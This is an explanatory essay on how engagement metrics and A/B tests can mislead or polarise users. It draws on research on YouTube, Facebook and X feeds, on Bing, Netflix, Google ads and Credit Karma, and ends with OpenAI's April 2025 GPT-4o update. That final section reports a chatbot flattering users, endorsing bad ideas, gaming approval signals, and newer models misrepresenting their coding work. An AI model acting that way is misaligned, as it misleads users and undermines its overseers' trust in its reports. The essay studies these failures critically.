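For each of 125 viewers, most of them consumers of far-right videos, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the person had really watched. The others let YouTube choose, by taking the top recommendation, a random one from the sidebar, or a random one from the homepage. The researchers calculated

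preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommender's videos

In the baseline estimates, following the recommender led to less partisan videos than the person had chosen, under all three rules. The difference was 0.029 for the top recommendation, 0.016 for the sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage, compared with a standard deviation of 0.08 across videos. This moderating effect grew with the number of far-right videos in the person's history.

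In another experiment, bots with a far-right watch history switched to videos that a moderate viewer had watched. The sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after 30 to 40 videos. The homepage became neutral on average after about 30, but still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommendations in 2023 did not pull passive viewers towards the extremes. It is weaker evidence about where the viewers' tastes came from, because they made their real choices on YouTube with recommendations on the screen, perhaps after years of using the site. The "preference" in the formula therefore includes any taste that earlier recommendations helped to form.

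### Why the YouTube studies disagree

One reason is that Chen and colleagues' study and both bot experiments came after YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content and harmful misinformation. YouTube later said that watch time from recommendations of such content had fallen by 50%. The studies therefore cannot show whether the earlier system radicalized people, and nobody outside YouTube can rebuild that system to test it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the most susceptible viewers may already have been radicalized by 2020.

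The change is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues' browsing records go back to 2016 and show no drift to the extremes within sessions. Much of the rest comes from differences in what the studies measured. Studies of comments tracked a small, unusually active group that moved toward the extremes over several years. Sock-puppet studies tested what YouTube recommends to an account that has a one-sided history and accepts every recommendation. Browsing records show what people choose to watch, and most people don't choose what the sock puppets were offered.

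### Half an hour of slanted videos

Recommending extreme videos radicalizes users only if the videos change their views. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In three of the experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose four more from lists of recommendations. Of the four recommendations in each list, two agreed with the video just watched if the list was balanced, and three if it was slanted.

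The slanted lists raised the share of like-minded videos people watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, but attitudes hardly moved. On a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Most comparisons showed no detectable shift. The largest exception, in one experiment, was a shift of 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

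The participants' opinions could change. Moderates randomly assigned a liberal first video differed afterwards from those assigned a conservative one by two or three times the smallest effect that the experiments could detect for the recommendations. In a fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos instead of choosing, and some sequences grew more extreme to imitate a rabbit hole. Across all four experiments, Liu and colleagues found no substantial polarizing effect from the recommendations or the fixed sequences.

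The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, much longer than in most persuasion experiments but very short compared with years of daily viewing. Many people have also already heard both sides of the debates over gun control and the minimum wage. For ethical reasons, the researchers avoided white nationalism and vaccine scepticism, where a viewer may know less and a false claim could do more damage.

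### Switching a feed's algorithm off

In a longer experiment during the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change. The researchers measured attitudes between two weeks and three months after the switch.

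Critics object that Facebook was not running its usual algorithm, because it had introduced emergency measures for the election. Merrill and Oremus report that after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the company brought back "Break the Glass" safety measures that it had undone. If such measures made the algorithmic feed calmer during the experiment, the comparison would understate the effect of the ordinary feed, though it would still show what the feed did under those conditions.

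Milli and colleagues raise the separate problem that if ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and publishers will write more of them. Those posts also appear in chronological feeds, so switching the algorithm off for some users doesn't remove this effect.

### Switching it on

Gauthier and colleagues point out that turning an algorithm off may not undo its effects. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the researchers could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. They randomly assigned users to one of the feeds for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study.

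| Change in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

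All the changes in the first column were statistically significant, and none in the second were. A combined index of attitudes moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction when the algorithm was switched on.

The researchers' explanation is that people started following conservative activists the algorithm had shown them. Those who had switched the algorithm on would afterwards have seen a 9 percentage point higher share of posts from conservative accounts, even in a chronological feed. Someone who then switches the algorithm off still follows those accounts, so little changes. This could also explain the null result on Facebook and Instagram, where users had spent years with the algorithm before the experiment removed it.

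The explanation is plausible but not proven. People who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways that also affect how they respond to political posts. Only 1,206 participants had started with that feed, and the effects seem to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

In the experiment, opinions shifted on particular issues, but party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change, so it also did not find radicalization in the usual sense. The survey questions were mostly about opinions, so the results cannot show whether the feed gave people false beliefs.

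### Moving hostile posts up or down

Hostility between parties did change when researchers controlled users' exposure to hostile posts more directly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), X users installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week. It moved posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party up for some people and down for others. Gauthier and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that reordering a feed can influence affective polarization, even though switching X's whole algorithm on or off did not.

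The two results need not conflict. The extension changed how much hostility people saw and left the rest of the feed mostly unchanged. X's algorithm changed many things at once. For example, it raised the share of posts from entertainment accounts from 42% to 52%, which may have diluted the effect of hostile posts. The extension result shows how a feed could affect people's feelings, but it doesn't measure how much X's own ranking affects them.

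### The case on each side and a test that could decide

People who believe that engagement ranking radicalizes users can combine these results to support their view. Facebook rewarded a reaction that was correlated with misinformation. Twitter's ranking promoted hostile posts that people said they did not want, and changing how many of these posts people see can change how they feel about the other party. On X, a few weeks of algorithmic ranking shifted political opinions and led people to follow activists whose posts they kept seeing. Most of the null results come from short experiments, people who had already used the algorithm for years, or YouTube after it changed its recommender.

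Even a rare effect could matter on a large platform. Suppose ranking doubled the share of people who adopt extreme views in a year, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Among 200 million users, that would be 200,000 more people, though an average across all users would barely change. An experiment would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, many more than took part in the X experiment.

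Sceptics can reply that the same reasoning makes the claim almost impossible to refute, and that a possible effect on a few people is not evidence of an actual one. Wherever researchers followed real viewers, extremist videos had a small audience, most of whom subscribed to the channels or came from other websites. Viewers did not move towards more extreme videos during long sessions, and the recommender offered people who watched a lot of far-right videos milder ones than they chose for themselves. Even recommendation lists that researchers deliberately slanted hardly changed opinions.

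The evidence so far favours sceptics who doubt that YouTube has caused mass radicalization since 2019. It supports them less for feeds such as X's, where ranking clearly promoted hostile posts and one experiment found that ranking changed users' opinions. The long-term effect on a susceptible minority is still unknown for every platform.

A study that could decide between them would start with new users, before the algorithm had influenced whom they followed. A platform would randomly assign them an engagement-ranked feed, a chronological one, or an engagement-ranked feed without posts that fact-checkers had found false, and keep them on it for at least a year. Researchers would recruit extra people with high levels of hostility or resentment, since Chen and colleagues found the extremist audience among such people. They would record what the platform recommended and what each person watched,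 on phones as well as computers, and regularly ask about specific false claims as well as political opinions. Afterward, everyone would get the same feed for several months so that researchers could see whether any differences lasted.

That design would still miss how ranking affects the people who write posts, because politicians and publishers won't change their style for a few thousand users. To measure this effect, a platform would have to change the ranking for whole countries or language communities and compare posts there with posts elsewhere.

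## What company records show about who knew

Company and court records sometimes show what the people running a platform knew, which experiments on users cannot. At Bing, a bug improved the search engine's main metrics. According to the FTC, Credit Karma staff knew that a claim misled people and used it because it worked. Netflix's artwork and Google's ad labels fall between these two cases.

### A bug that improved Bing's figures

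*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. If the increases were 10% and 30%, revenue per query rose by about 18%. Bing's top executives wanted a larger share of web searches and more revenue per search, and the bug appeared to help with both.

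People had to search again, and they also clicked more ads, which had become more relevant compared with the results around them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better metric, they split the number of queries into three parts:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

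A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test, the software's traffic split sets the number of users, so that number can't be used to judge which version is better. Queries per session is ambiguous because it may rise when people are struggling and fall when they have given up. Sessions per user is easier to interpret, since satisfied people come back more often. The team made it a key part of Bing's criterion for judging experiments.

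Suppose a typical user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries a month. A bug raises queries per session to 2.3 and cuts sessions to 9.6. The user now makes about 22 queries a month, so a team would adopt the bug if it judged changes by total queries, but not if it judged them by sessions.

Sessions per user is still a proxy, and a small drop in visits is hard to detect. For several of Bing's key metrics, running a test longer did not make the estimated effect more precise.

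Nobody intended to make the results worse, and the paper presents the bug as a reason to change the criterion. Poor results are also not necessarily misleading. Some people may have clicked an ad knowing it was an ad, because it was the most useful link on the page. The case is strong evidence that a score can reward something bad for users, but not that the score rewarded deception.

According to *Introduction and Motivation*, Bing's later criterion weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other measures. Bing also has an automatic alert for revenue that looks too good to be true. Kohavi explains in the textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that the cause is usually a serious bug, such as a page that shows only ads because the rest is broken. But one alert came from a new layout for ad titles that did raise revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in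 the US, without significantly hurting the main user measures. Bing repeated that test several times, which can rule out a bug or a fluke but doesn't show whether people understood what they were clicking on.

Managers can also see a metric's flaws before any test exposes them. In 2019, Google feared it would miss its revenue goals for search and declared a seven-week internal emergency. Search Engine Land's *Ex-Google Search head worried his team was too involved with ads* quotes Ben Gomes, then head of search, as writing that Google could easily increase queries "in user negative ways", for example by turning off spelling correction. He later testified that he was describing things Google would never do.

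In another email, which the Department of Justice (2023) released as a trial exhibit, the writer asked about quick changes "we know will increase queries". One suggestion was to put more space around the search box so that it stood out. That would mislead nobody, but the writer was choosing changes for their effect on the number of queries. Gomes and the head of advertising agreed to count groups of queries instead, according to Gizmodo's *New Google Trial Docs May Explain Why Search Sucks So Bad Now*. Google told Gizmodo that its ads systems do not affect the unpaid results.

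### Netflix's choice of pictures

Netflix shows its members a picture for each film or series. It first used a bandit algorithm to look for the one picture per title that would "earn the most plays from the largest fraction of our members" (Netflix TechBlog, 2017). In 2017 it described a system that chooses the picture separately for each member.

Netflix's slides for the software conference QCon (2018) describe this system as a contextual bandit, which chooses a picture based on the member, the device and the page. It updates its choices to increase a reward, a number that depends on how the member responds. Like simpler bandits, it can still show some pictures at random.

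Netflix gives the example of *Pulp Fiction*, for which someone who has watched many films with Uma Thurman might respond to a picture of her, and a fan of John Travolta to a picture of him. Netflix uses data to determine which signals matter, rather than writing such rules by hand. Both actors have large parts in the film, so neither picture would mislead anyone about the cast. But the same method could select a picture of somebody who is hardly in the film.

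In October 2018 the podcast creator Stacia L. Brown asked other Black Netflix users whether they were getting posters like hers. Her poster for *Like Father*, a film starring Kristen Bell and Kelsey Grammer, showed two Black actors who she estimated had about ten minutes of screen time and 20 lines between them. Colorlines' *Is Netflix Misleading You Based on Your Race?* (2018) reproduced her posts. Highsnobiety reported that her poster for *Love Actually* seemed to advertise a romance between Chiwetel Ejiofor and Keira Knightley. Her posters for three other titles showed Black actors who did not appear on the posters some white users got.

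Netflix said reports that it used demographics to personalize pictures were untrue. In its statement to NewsOne, it said that it does not ask members for their race, gender or ethnicity, and that it uses only their viewing history. It said the pictures were meant to help people decide what to watch.

The reply and the complaints can both be accurate. If people who have watched many films with Black leads are more likely to play a film advertised with Black actors, a bandit algorithm can learn this from viewing history alone. Black viewers would then probably see pictures of Black actors more often, even though the system has no record of anyone's race. Facebook's ad delivery system did something similar with job ads run by Ali and colleagues.

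That explanation is likely but unproven. The only evidence is screenshots that users posted, and nobody outside Netflix knows how often the system chose a minor actor or whether those pictures attracted more viewers. Someone at Netflix, or some software, also had to include the picture of the two supporting actors among the candidates. The public statements do not explain why, though wanting a wide range of pictures would be reason enough.

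There is no evidence that anyone at Netflix set out to mislead Black viewers, and the system could easily have selected pictures without accounting for what those viewers expected. Once the complaints were public, the company knew that some members felt deceived by particular pictures. In its statement, it defended the system but did not say whether those pictures were misleading.

Netflix could have investigated with data it already had. The bandit shows some pictures at random, which creates a small experiment. If people who started *Like Father* after seeing the supporting actors stopped watching much sooner than people who started it after seeing the stars, the picture of the supporting actors had probably misled some viewers.

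### Google's ad labels

On January 13, 2020, Google added a small icon of the website's logo to each unpaid result in desktop search and put a bold black "Ad" label in the same position on each ad, which made the two kinds of result look much more alike. Google said the design would help people see where information came from, while critics called it an attempt to earn more from ads, according to Fox Business' *Google backtracks on new Search results design after backlash*.

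Eleven days later, Google announced that it would experiment with changes to the icons. Search Engine Land's *Google to experiment with more desktop search changes* printed the full statement, in which Google said that "early tests for desktop were positive" and that users had liked the same design on phones, where it had appeared in May 2019. Google planned to change the icons beside unpaid results, not the ad label, but removing the icons would make ads easier to pick out. Search Engine Roundtable (2020) relayed one user's report on January 28 that the ads had their old look again.

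Google did not say what the tests had measured. "Positive" could mean that people found what they wanted faster, said they liked the page, or clicked more ads. Gizmodo puts advertising at about 80% of Google's revenue, so someone very likely looked at ad clicks before the launch. It is less clear whether anyone measured how well people could recognize an ad. Google had done so before. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google said its tests of an earlier change to a green label had found no effect on people's ability to tell ads from other results.

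Outside data on the 2020 change are mixed. Digiday's *Google's latest search results change further blurs what's an ad* reports that one agency compared the weeks before and after the change for four clients and found that desktop click-through rates on their ads rose by 4% to 10.5%. But a consultant who checked 50 clients found little difference, and another agency noticed no effect. Click-through rates normally vary from week to week, and none of the three had a control group.

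When Google introduced the design on phones in 2019, one search consultant made the logo beside his own site's unpaid listing look like the "Ad" label, and the listing got fewer clicks. He tested only one site, but the result fits Edelman and Gilchrist's finding that people are less likely to click on something they recognize as an ad.

The design may also have led people to make the opposite mistake and take unpaid results for ads. The marketing firm Yard tested the phone version and found that this happened slightly more often than before, according to Input's *Google Search changes ads to make them look less like ads*. If so, the new look could have made ads harder to identify without necessarily increasing clicks on them.

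Even a real increase in clicks might not last. In March 2014 Google introduced a design that made ads blend in with other results, and people clicked on them more. Search Engine Land's *New Google Ad Format Only Changed User Behavior For 3 Months* (2014) found that the gain later disappeared for some of the most common ads from Groupon, a shopping company. If users had learned to spot the ads again, a two-week test would have covered only the period when they were confused.

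According to a transcript published by The Capitol Forum (2023), a Google witness in the antitrust trial testified in October 2023 that the company tries its best to label ads conspicuously. The witness also cited user studies in which people considering a purchase wanted to see a suitable number of well-matched ads. Those studies concern whether people want ads, not whether they recognize them.

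Based on these records, the designers may have had the purpose Google stated, and the test may have rewarded something harmless. But Google had studied ad labels for years and knew that their appearance could affect whether people recognized ads. If Google measured recognition this time, it has not published the results, which would show whether it knowingly accepted some confusion. If it did not, it chose to launch without information it knew how to get.

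Google now groups text ads under a larger "Sponsored results" label that stays on the screen as people scroll, with a button to hide the ads. The company says that in its tests, this design helped people navigate the top of the page more easily.

### Credit Karma's "pre-approved" offers

Credit Karma offers free credit scores and recommends credit cards and loans from other companies. Between February 2018 and April 2021, it told many members that they were "pre-approved" for an offer. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Credit Karma, LLC* (2022), alleges that the lenders had not approved these people. For many of the offers, the lender turned down almost a third of applicants. Applying could also lower a person's credit score, because the lender checked their credit record.

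In Credit Karma's A/B tests, telling members they were "pre-approved" got more clicks than telling them they had "Excellent" odds of approval. The public version of the complaint omits the size of the increase, but it quotes an internal document that attributed the increase to the "certainty" the wording gave people. It also quotes other material about the "profitability" of marketing such offers.

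One example email said that approval was not guaranteed but that 90% of pre-approved applicants got the card, a figure the FTC also calls false. A fuller disclaimer was in small print more than 20 lines below the first "Apply now" link.

In its training materials, the company also told customer service staff to expect questions from people whom a lender had declined for a pre-approved card. One support worker wrote to a customer that if someone only has a good chance of approval, "then we should call it that".

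The FTC treated the test results as evidence that Credit Karma knew its claim conveyed false certainty. In a post for businesses, it alleged that the company "knew what it was doing" when it rejected other ways to describe the offers. In American Banker's *Credit Karma fined $3 million for falsely advertising credit card pre-approvals*, an outside analyst took a similar view of the training materials, though he thought Credit Karma might have believed the rules on pre-approval did not apply to it because it does not issue cards.

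The word "false" is the FTC's, however. The quoted document attributes the result to certainty, and an employee who believed that members were pre-approved could have seen that certainty as a benefit to them. The small print gives this reading some support, because it told members that they had met American Express's criteria for a pre-approved offer. The people who read the test results may also never have seen the complaints that reached customer support. The FTC's complaint combines what different parts of the company knew, which is enough to show that the company had the information but not that any one person put it together.

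Still, this is much stronger evidence of knowledge than exists for Netflix or Google. Someone at Credit Karma had recorded why the wording worked, and someone else had recorded that customers were finding out it was wrong. The company went on using "pre-approved" for about three years, whatever the person who first wrote it intended.

### The order and the company's objections

Credit Karma settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's final order, dated January 19, 2023, required it to pay $3 million and barred it from making misleading or unsupported claims about approval or the odds of approval. For five years, the company must also record its user research on these claims, including A/B tests, surveys and recordings of how people use its pages, and it must keep each record for five years. The order lasts at least 20 years, and each violation could cost the company up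 to $46,517.

The records requirement matters because the FTC used test results to argue that the company knew. A company under such an order cannot lawfully delete an awkward result. But the order requires the company only to keep the results of any research it does, so the company also has a reason to run fewer tests of what people understand.

In *FTC Agreement Allows Company to Maintain Focus on Helping Members* (2022), Credit Karma says that it fundamentally disagrees with the allegations, that they concern a small subset of its offers, and that it had already stopped using the term at issue. The company told American Banker that it could not verify the FTC's numbers and that fewer than 1,500 people had ever contacted it about anything related to the allegations. It also denied using dark patterns and said that its agreement with the FTC does not mention them, according to PYMNTS's *FTC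 Finalizes Consent Order Requiring Credit Karma to Pay $3M*. The order does not use the phrase "dark patterns", but the complaint does.

Its best argument is that lenders pay it only when they approve a member, so it gains nothing from an application that fails. This does give it a reason to avoid hopeless applicants. But a misleading claim can still pay if it also attracts people whom the lender accepts, as in this invented example:

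| Out of 1,000 people who see the offer | "Excellent" odds | "Pre-approved" |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 40 | 60 |
| Lender approves | 32 | 42 |
| Lender turns down | 8 | 18 |

The company earns about 31% more when it uses "pre-approved", but more than twice as many people are turned down. Being paid for approvals limits how much harm is profitable, but it does not align the company's interests with those of the extra applicants who are rejected.

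Credit Karma also said that its members' approval rate for cards was over 50% higher than the national average. That comparison uses its own figures for late 2021, after it had stopped using the term "pre-approved", and national figures for 2020. Even if the service helps people find cards they can get, having good odds of approval is different from being pre-approved.

The small number of complaints is weak evidence too. PYMNTS's *FTC Begins Refunding $2.5 Million in Credit Karma Deception Case* reports that in October 2024 the FTC began sending more than $2.5 million to 50,994 people, at least 34 times the number who had contacted the company. Many rejected applicants probably blame their credit record or the lender, not the wording of an email, so a company that waits for complaints will underestimate how many customers it has misled.

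### Is the selection still blind once somebody approves it?

Credit Karma's case raises a serious objection to the idea that content can mislead without anyone intending it. Once somebody decides to keep the winner of an A/B test, the content is live because of that decision, and blaming the test is only an excuse. Calling the process blind could let companies avoid responsibility for decisions their own managers made.

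The usual reply is that a dashboard shows which variant won, but not why. Microsoft's experience supports this. Kohavi and colleagues write that each of their puzzling results took weeks or months to explain. In one, a team added code that slightly slowed the page after each click on a search result, and recorded clicks rose because the delay gave browsers more time to report clicks that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. It would have been easy to conclude instead that people liked the change. If specialists can misread whether users clicked more at all, an ordinary product team can easily misread what users were thinking.

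Investigating every winner that thoroughly is also impractical. Google ran about 12,000 experiments in 2009, and roughly 1,200 of them led to changes. If explaining each change took four weeks of work, explaining them all would have taken about 100 people a year.

But a manager can check whether a variant is true without knowing why it won. Anyone at Credit Karma could have asked a lender whether it had approved the members who got the emails, and anyone who has watched a film can tell when the people on its poster are barely in it. The reply is more convincing when the variant looks innocent by itself but still leaves users with a false belief, as an ad label might. The team would have to ask users to find that out, and it may not think to do so if it has no reason to be suspicious.

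The objection also applies differently to automatic systems. People at Netflix approve the reward, the set of candidate pictures and the decision to let the bandit algorithm run, but no employee approves each picture it shows. Any judgement of what they intended therefore has to be about those choices.

Repeated experience also weakens a company's claim that it didn't know. If deception is as predictable a result of this testing as Willis believes, a company may know that some of its winning versions mislead people, even if it doesn't know which ones. This is less than knowing that a particular email is false, but the company is still choosing not to look if it doesn't check for misleading versions, at least when it runs thousands of tests and can afford to inspect a sample.

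Knowing that a selection was blind therefore doesn't help much in judging whether the organization should have found out why the variant won. How much a company must know before it breaks the law is a separate question, which also arose in the FTC's case over Amazon Prime.

### Why the known cases are not typical

Misleading designs that win A/B tests are much more likely to become public than harmless ones. Microsoft's property site tested six designs for a "Find a home" box, and the winner raised revenue by almost 10%. Kohavi and colleagues use this test as a routine example, but most tests like it are never published.

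Suppose that 1% of Google's 1,200 changes in a year misled people, and that a misleading change had a one in four chance of attracting public attention, compared with one in 1,000 for a harmless change. The public would hear of about three misleading changes and one harmless one. Someone who judged by those four would conclude that most changes misled people, when 99% did not.

Public records probably also exaggerate how often companies knew. Regulators tend to bring cases where they have found a revealing document, as at Credit Karma, but a team that unknowingly adopted a misleading variant leaves no memo explaining why it worked. Companies have little reason to publish mistakes they kept, so their own publications are biased toward problems they understood and fixed, such as Bing's bug, after which the team improved its metric.

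Other well-known cases, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, became public through users' complaints, so they cannot show how many misleading variants went unnoticed. To estimate that number, researchers would need to take a random sample of a company's past tests and check what users believed when they clicked.

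## The GPT-4o update that user tests favoured

Companies also A/B test chatbots. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas, partly because it did well in one such test. Researchers call this sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI gave its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2.

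In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI trained each update partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combined signals such as whether an answer was correct, whether it was safe and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier chats and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

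Before launching the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared prompts, and asked expert staff to chat with it. It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users, measuring thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The offline results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some experts said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

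The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

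### What training did and what the A/B test did

Training on approval shaped the behaviour, and the A/B test let it through. One user mockingly asked the updated model whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. Suppose that training scores two possible answers to such a question, with these invented figures:

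| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| User approval | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total if approval counts for 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Total if approval counts for 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Once approval counts for more than 37.5% of the reward, training favours the flattering answer, even though the main signal still scores the candid one higher and nobody has decided to reward flattery. OpenAI does not give the real weights in its account.

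OpenAI could use the A/B test only to choose among models it had already trained. The test was also a poor check on that training, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up and then counted thumbs-up when deciding whether to release it. If users tend to approve of flattery, it raises both the training reward and the test result. The expert testers were a more independent check, since they judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

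Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. Even if an update made all 70 much worse, the group's average satisfaction would hardly change, and some of the 70 might use the chatbot more.

Approval may not be the only source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) questions whether data on people's preferences makes models sycophantic, and measures how often small open models give in to users' objections at each published stage of training. Giving in to objections differs from the effusive praise of the updated GPT-4o, so the two may have different causes.

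### When flattery misleads

Few people take "Great question!" as a serious assessment, so it misleads hardly anyone. But a user who believes a chatbot when it says a soggy cereal café has potential might put their savings into it. A chatbot that agrees with a user's false claim also misleads them, by making them more confident in it.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to look preferable without improving their responses, which is approval gaming. In experiments described in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, people who received sycophantic answers were more likely to think they were right and less likely to say they should apologize. They were also more likely to say they would use the chatbot again, so a company that measured only return visits would have counted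 the sycophancy as an improvement.

Some of what OpenAI described was harmful but not necessarily misleading, since the update also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The April update is only part of a larger problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. In another conversation they describe, the chatbot told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet. The conversations took place over several months, and the update was live for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of them. OpenAI and some others say it is unclear how far chatbots cause such crises in people who might have become ill anyway.

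### What employees told reporters

In its account, OpenAI doesn't explain how users in the test showed that they liked the model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

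According to one member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, the team said that HH felt off. Its replies contained too much praise for users and too many attempts to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem outside the formal test. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a more specific warning than "slightly off" before the launch, even if the people who decided to launch never saw the channel.

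The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let its evaluations and A/B tests overrule the experts (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). In OpenAI's defence, experts are often wrong about what users want, as Microsoft's tests showed. A feeling that something is off is also hard to weigh against data. It deserves more weight the more often such warnings prove correct, but the public record does not include the times when testers objected to a harmless update.

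The complaints after the launch did not prove that the A/B test had measured approval wrongly. They came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and the average user may well have liked HH. If so, the test correctly measured what people liked, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat that as enough reason to launch.

Nobody appears to have wanted a sycophantic model, and OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time before the launch. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* reports that staff had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers before April. ChatGPT collected these choices millions of times a day, and staff called the method "local user preference optimization". Engineers kept relying on such data in later updates, although some colleagues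 had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

### What OpenAI promised to change

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change helps only if people eventually recognise that the model is flattering them.

In its fuller account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, if necessary on qualitative evidence, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It planned to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It said it would announce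 even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations.

The rollback solved only part of the problem. OpenAI said it had restored a version with more balanced responses. That version, a late-March update known internally as GG, was one of "the last couple of" updates that chief executive Sam Altman had said were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

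### Whether the changes held

The clearest sign of improvement came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, a safety document published with GPT-5, lists minimizing sycophancy among the model's advances. *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes the results. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model 0.052. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI was therefore measuring sycophancy in its user tests, which it had not done in April, and could use the measure as a guardrail metric.

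Many users disliked GPT-5, which they found cold, and OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That month OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reported that an update developed with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses to users in distress by 65–80%.

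In December 2025 Altman sent staff a memo asking them to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025). OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balanced feedback with expert review and extensive testing. OpenAI had never said it would stop training on approval, so the memo didn't break its promises of May. But continuing to train on approval meant that the pressure towards flattery remained, and OpenAI had to keep counteracting it.

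OpenAI's documents from 2026 suggest that it has kept some of its promises about process. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports safety evaluations for an incremental update, whereas the April 2025 update came with little explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block a model before most employees use it, though OpenAI introduced these because of security risks rather than flattery. GPT-6 Astra also did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in long simulated conversations that tested for emotional reliance. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, Astra misrepresented its work a quarter as often as Sol. These results are encouraging, but a model that describes its own work accurately can still overpraise a user's work.

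None of these scores shows what OpenAI does when users like a model but its testers distrust it, as happened in April 2025.

### Flattery in newer models

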